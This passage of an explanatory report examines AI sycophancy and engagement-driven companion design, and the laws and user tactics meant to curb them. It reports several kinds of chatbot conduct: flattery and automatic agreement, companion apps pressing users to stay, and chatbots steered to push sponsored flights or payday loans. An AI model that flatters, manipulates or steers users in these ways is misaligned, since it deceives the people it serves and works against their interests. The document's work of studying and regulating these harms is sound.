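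A sycophancy test is used later, when the company decides whether to release a version. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to add such tests and to approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions first, in an "alpha" phase. But it didn't commit to a score at which a version fails, so the decision still depends on the company's judgement. In April 2025, the company gave good A/B results more weight than testers' doubts. GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores show that OpenAI can reduce the problem, but they don't show that a bad score would stop it from releasing a popular version.

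The evidence is better for making AI products less relationship-seeking by default. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the cold versions caused less attachment than the warm ones, were just as helpful, and became more engaging with time. But some users of the coldest version felt worse after saying goodbye to it, so a neutral default seems better than a very cold one.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the more ambitious proposal that providers offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. The user would choose a role for the model: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that helps with thinking, or a coach that challenges the user. The model would have to justify its disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Its training would also take account of harm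 to other people, such as the user's spouse.

Nobody has tested this optional coaching mode as a whole. The closest evidence is the *RLHS* experiment, in which training on ratings given after simulated consequences produced more useful advice. Adding the option also leaves the ordinary mode unchanged, and the people most drawn to validation may be the least likely to choose coaching.

Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel had 1,035 American adults discuss strongly held political positions with a chatbot that challenged them. One version was blunt, another hedged and acknowledged the other view, and a third also paraphrased what people said and asked questions. People who talked to the third version became less extreme, less hostile to opponents and more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them. This suggests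 that a company can remove automatic agreement from a chatbot while keeping its considerate manner. It is unclear whether users would return to such a chatbot as often, which may decide whether a company adopts this approach.

### Notices, reminders, memory and personality settings

Several laws require a notice that the user is talking to an AI, and adding one costs little. The notice can correct a user who thinks a person is typing, but it made almost no difference to how persuasive the AI was in the experiment described earlier. "Sponsored" labels and warnings about sycophancy have also had little reliable effect.

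OpenAI has displayed break reminders during long sessions since August 2025, but has not shown that they reduce dependence. Reminders also miss most users if they appear only after hours of continuous use. In the month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so a reminder set to appear after three hours would rarely have appeared. It would appear often for someone like the man who talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours about his formula, but he might not have wanted to stop.

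Limiting memory should reduce sycophancy in some models, since Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made several models more agreeable. OpenAI has also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so a company that wants to reduce attachment would have to change something else.

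Selectable personalities let users choose between a plain assistant and a chatty one. But a setting labelled "warm" may change the substance of a model's answers as well as their tone. Training for warmth made models less accurate in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, and steering towards relationship-seeking made Kirk and colleagues' model more sycophantic. A company that offers five personalities should therefore test all five for accuracy and sycophancy, not just the default.

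### What users can ask for

Many assistants let users save a standing instruction, such as "tell me when I'm wrong". Naveed and Fain tested something similar by telling GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement. This version gave in to a user's wrong answers less often than the default. Their instruction was in the system prompt, which usually has more authority than a user's message, so a user's own instruction may work less well. People were less satisfied with the version told to prioritise accuracy, and some users might delete their instruction after a few blunt replies.

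For sponsored recommendations, Maier and colleagues tested four short requests that a user could add in the flight-booking experiment.

| Request added by the user | Sponsored picks, ten open models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
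| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

On GPT-4o, the user's table request reduced sponsored picks to zero, while the booking site's instruction to serve only the customer reduced them from 45% to 26%.

The table itself probably helps less than the title *Just Ask for a Table* suggests. The request also asked for the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was never the cheapest. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well. The method therefore suits purchases where the user can state a clear criterion, such as price. It would be less help to someone choosing a novel or asking whether a policy is wise.

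The request to disregard sponsorship needs no such criterion, but the user has to suspect there is a sponsor. In the book experiment, most people who talked to a persuasive chatbot reported no bias. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching the table request in schools, and expect price-comparison sites to limit how much a steered chatbot can overcharge. They don't think either measure would protect someone in financial trouble whose chatbot recommends a payday lender, because that person can't shop around. They think safety training is the only remedy in that case, though they did not test the four requests there.

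### What the laws cover

| Law or inquiry | Status in December 2026 | Main group protected | Does it reach the business incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | In force since July 2026 | Users of emotional AI services in China | Partly, through bans on designs that induce dependence |
| New York's 2025 law | In force | Users of AI companions | No |
| New York's 2026 law | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Minors, and users of unverified age | Partly, through the loss of profits from violations |
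| California's SB 243 | In force | All companion users, with extra rules for known minors | No |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Children | Partly, through limits on time and advertising |
| EU AI Act | Ban on manipulation in force since February 2025, disclosure rule since August 2026 | People in the EU | Only where manipulation is likely to cause significant harm |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | Mainly children and teenagers | It asks about the incentive but sets no rules |

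### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's rules apply to services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar tools, unless these also involve such interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not cater excessively to users, make them dependent or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions. Companies also may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors.

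China's rules require a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation. This prohibits the tactic De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, including the effective "one more thing" message. The rules also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) presents the reminder as a general requirement, whereas the law firm Latham & Watkins says it applies to users who show signs of excessive dependence. Under the law firm's reading, a company has to detect dependence before it reminds anyone.

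In Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), the dean of a Chinese law school argues that the rules will push companies away from maximum immersion and user "stickiness". The fines alone are unlikely to do that, because the highest is about $30,000, the revenue from 300 subscribers in the earlier subscription example. The power to suspend a service is a much bigger threat.

ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that their assistants, Doubao and Qwen, would drop custom agents, which had let users give a chatbot a fixed name and personality. Chen (2026) notes in *Are we human?* that the timing coincided with the new rules, though Doubao's notice cited only "product function adjustments". Alibaba gave Qwen users six days before it disabled the agents they had created, after which they would lose access to their old conversations. Removing a feature like this makes a product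 less human-like without changing how the company measures success. It can also hurt the people the rules were meant to protect, as the protests over GPT-4o's retirement suggest.

### New York and California

New York's first companion law, passed in 2025, requires companies to have protocols for suicidal users and to tell users that the companion isn't human, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*. The second law is much broader. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 features that companies may not offer to minors, including claims to be human or to feel emotions, claims of a personal relationship with the user, flattery and sycophancy, and unprompted questions about feelings. The law also bans putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails.

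Companies must remove these features for everyone in New York whose age they haven't checked, and a user's own claim to be an adult doesn't count as a check. A company can be penalised up to $25,000 for a violation, and a court can make it give up its profits from the violation and destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. These penalties affect the incentive more directly than an on-screen notice does.

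Some of the 12 bans fit the evidence better than others. Agreement changed how right people felt in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so a ban on sycophancy addresses a demonstrated effect. The law also bans replies framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", but a company could comply by replacing "I think the second essay is better" with "The second essay is better". This would probably influence the user about as much. The law doesn't address one-sided selection of facts unless that counts as sycophancy.

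The limit on memory could backfire. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or well-being from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago. Read literally, this would stop the chatbot from taking extra care with a teenager who had mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before. The text has no explicit exception for using the information to protect the user.

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires suicide protocols and, where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, a notice that it is an AI. It also requires companies to remind users they know are minors, every three hours, to take a break. The newer SB 1119 limits minors' time and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

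*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes the bill's June version, which set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day that only a parent could change. That version also required companies to prevent chatbots from urging children to return, soliciting gifts or showing product ads during chats. Legislators amended the bill again before it became law, so its final details may differ. If these provisions survived, a child's extra messages would earn a company much less from ads and credits, though the company would still gain when a family renewed a subscription.

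The June version defined a sycophantic reply as one that validates the user for "the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". This targets the business motive, but it makes a violation harder to prove, because outsiders can see the flattery but not the reason for it. It could also miss harmful flattery that doesn't increase use. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra sycophancy removed most of the benefit of the chat without making people keener to return. The bill's annual independent audits could help if auditors see a company's A/B tests and internal messages.

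### Europe and the US federal government

The EU AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Steering someone towards one novel instead of another would hardly qualify. Promoting payday loans to people in financial trouble might, because the act separately bans exploiting a person's economic situation in ways likely to cause such harm. Violating either ban can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2.5 billion on OpenAI's projected 2026 revenue. The act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

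The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The answers could show whether a company knew that flattery improved retention, which outside experiments can't reveal. However, the inquiry doesn't require the companies to change their products.

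American states are also using general consumer protection law, which covers adults. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

### Should adults be free to choose a warm companion?

New York's law lets adults use a flattering or romantic chatbot, but they may have to prove their age first. Popular AI (2026) raises this objection in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, and asks where encouragement becomes prohibited flattery. The law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. It presumably allows "Good start, but the second paragraph contradicts the first", but it is unclear whether it allows "Great question!"

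The scope is also hard to define. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring tools and coding assistants, which don't pose the risks of a companion. The final law exempts research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other subjects, so it covers a coding assistant that will also discuss a breakup. That is inconvenient for the assistant's maker, but people discuss their private lives with general assistants, and a law limited to products sold as companions would miss those conversations.

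Warm companions may also improve users' well-being and even their relationships with other people, as Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) accept in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They judge harm by asking whether people would be better off without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. By the second comparison, a companion could comfort a lonely person and still be harmful, if a version that didn't beg them to stay would have comforted them equally well. This is a reason to ban specific tactics, such as begging users to stay, without restricting warmth.

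Kirk and colleagues' trial offers limited support to both sides. Warm versions slightly improved people's mood after each conversation but had no measurable effect on their well-being after a month. The average user neither gained nor lost much, which makes it hard to justify a ban for adults. But an average can hide a few people who benefit greatly, such as the GPT-4o user who said it talked him out of suicide, and others who become dependent.

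Respecting users' freedom of choice also means deciding which of their wishes to follow when those wishes conflict. Knox and colleagues liken serving a user's immediate wish to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Similarly, a person may want a daily limit in the morning and resent it that night. A limit that adults set for themselves, and can change only after a day's delay, would respect the earlier wish without letting a government or company decide for them. This is only a proposal, and nobody would have to use it.

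Users' stated wishes may not reduce the incentive either, because they can differ from what users choose. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that in a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, 77% wanted AI to do better at offering other viewpoints and corrections. But when Ibrahim and colleagues had people try three unlabelled chatbots, more than half picked the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep using.

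A company may therefore hesitate to make its product less flattering if its rivals don't do the same. Suppose the change lowers the monthly renewal rate in the earlier subscription example from 80% to 78%. The average subscriber then stays for about 4.5 months instead of five, and revenue per subscriber falls from $100 to about $91. Some of the subscribers who leave will go to a more flattering rival. If every company had to make the same change, subscribers would have fewer flattering alternatives, and each company would lose less revenue.

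A shared rule could therefore suit a company that wants to flatter less, and OpenAI supported SB 1119. Other businesses opposed the bill. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its requirements too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network argued that they would cost start-ups disproportionately. The second objection has some force, because an annual audit that OpenAI could easily afford might be a serious expense for a company with ten employees.
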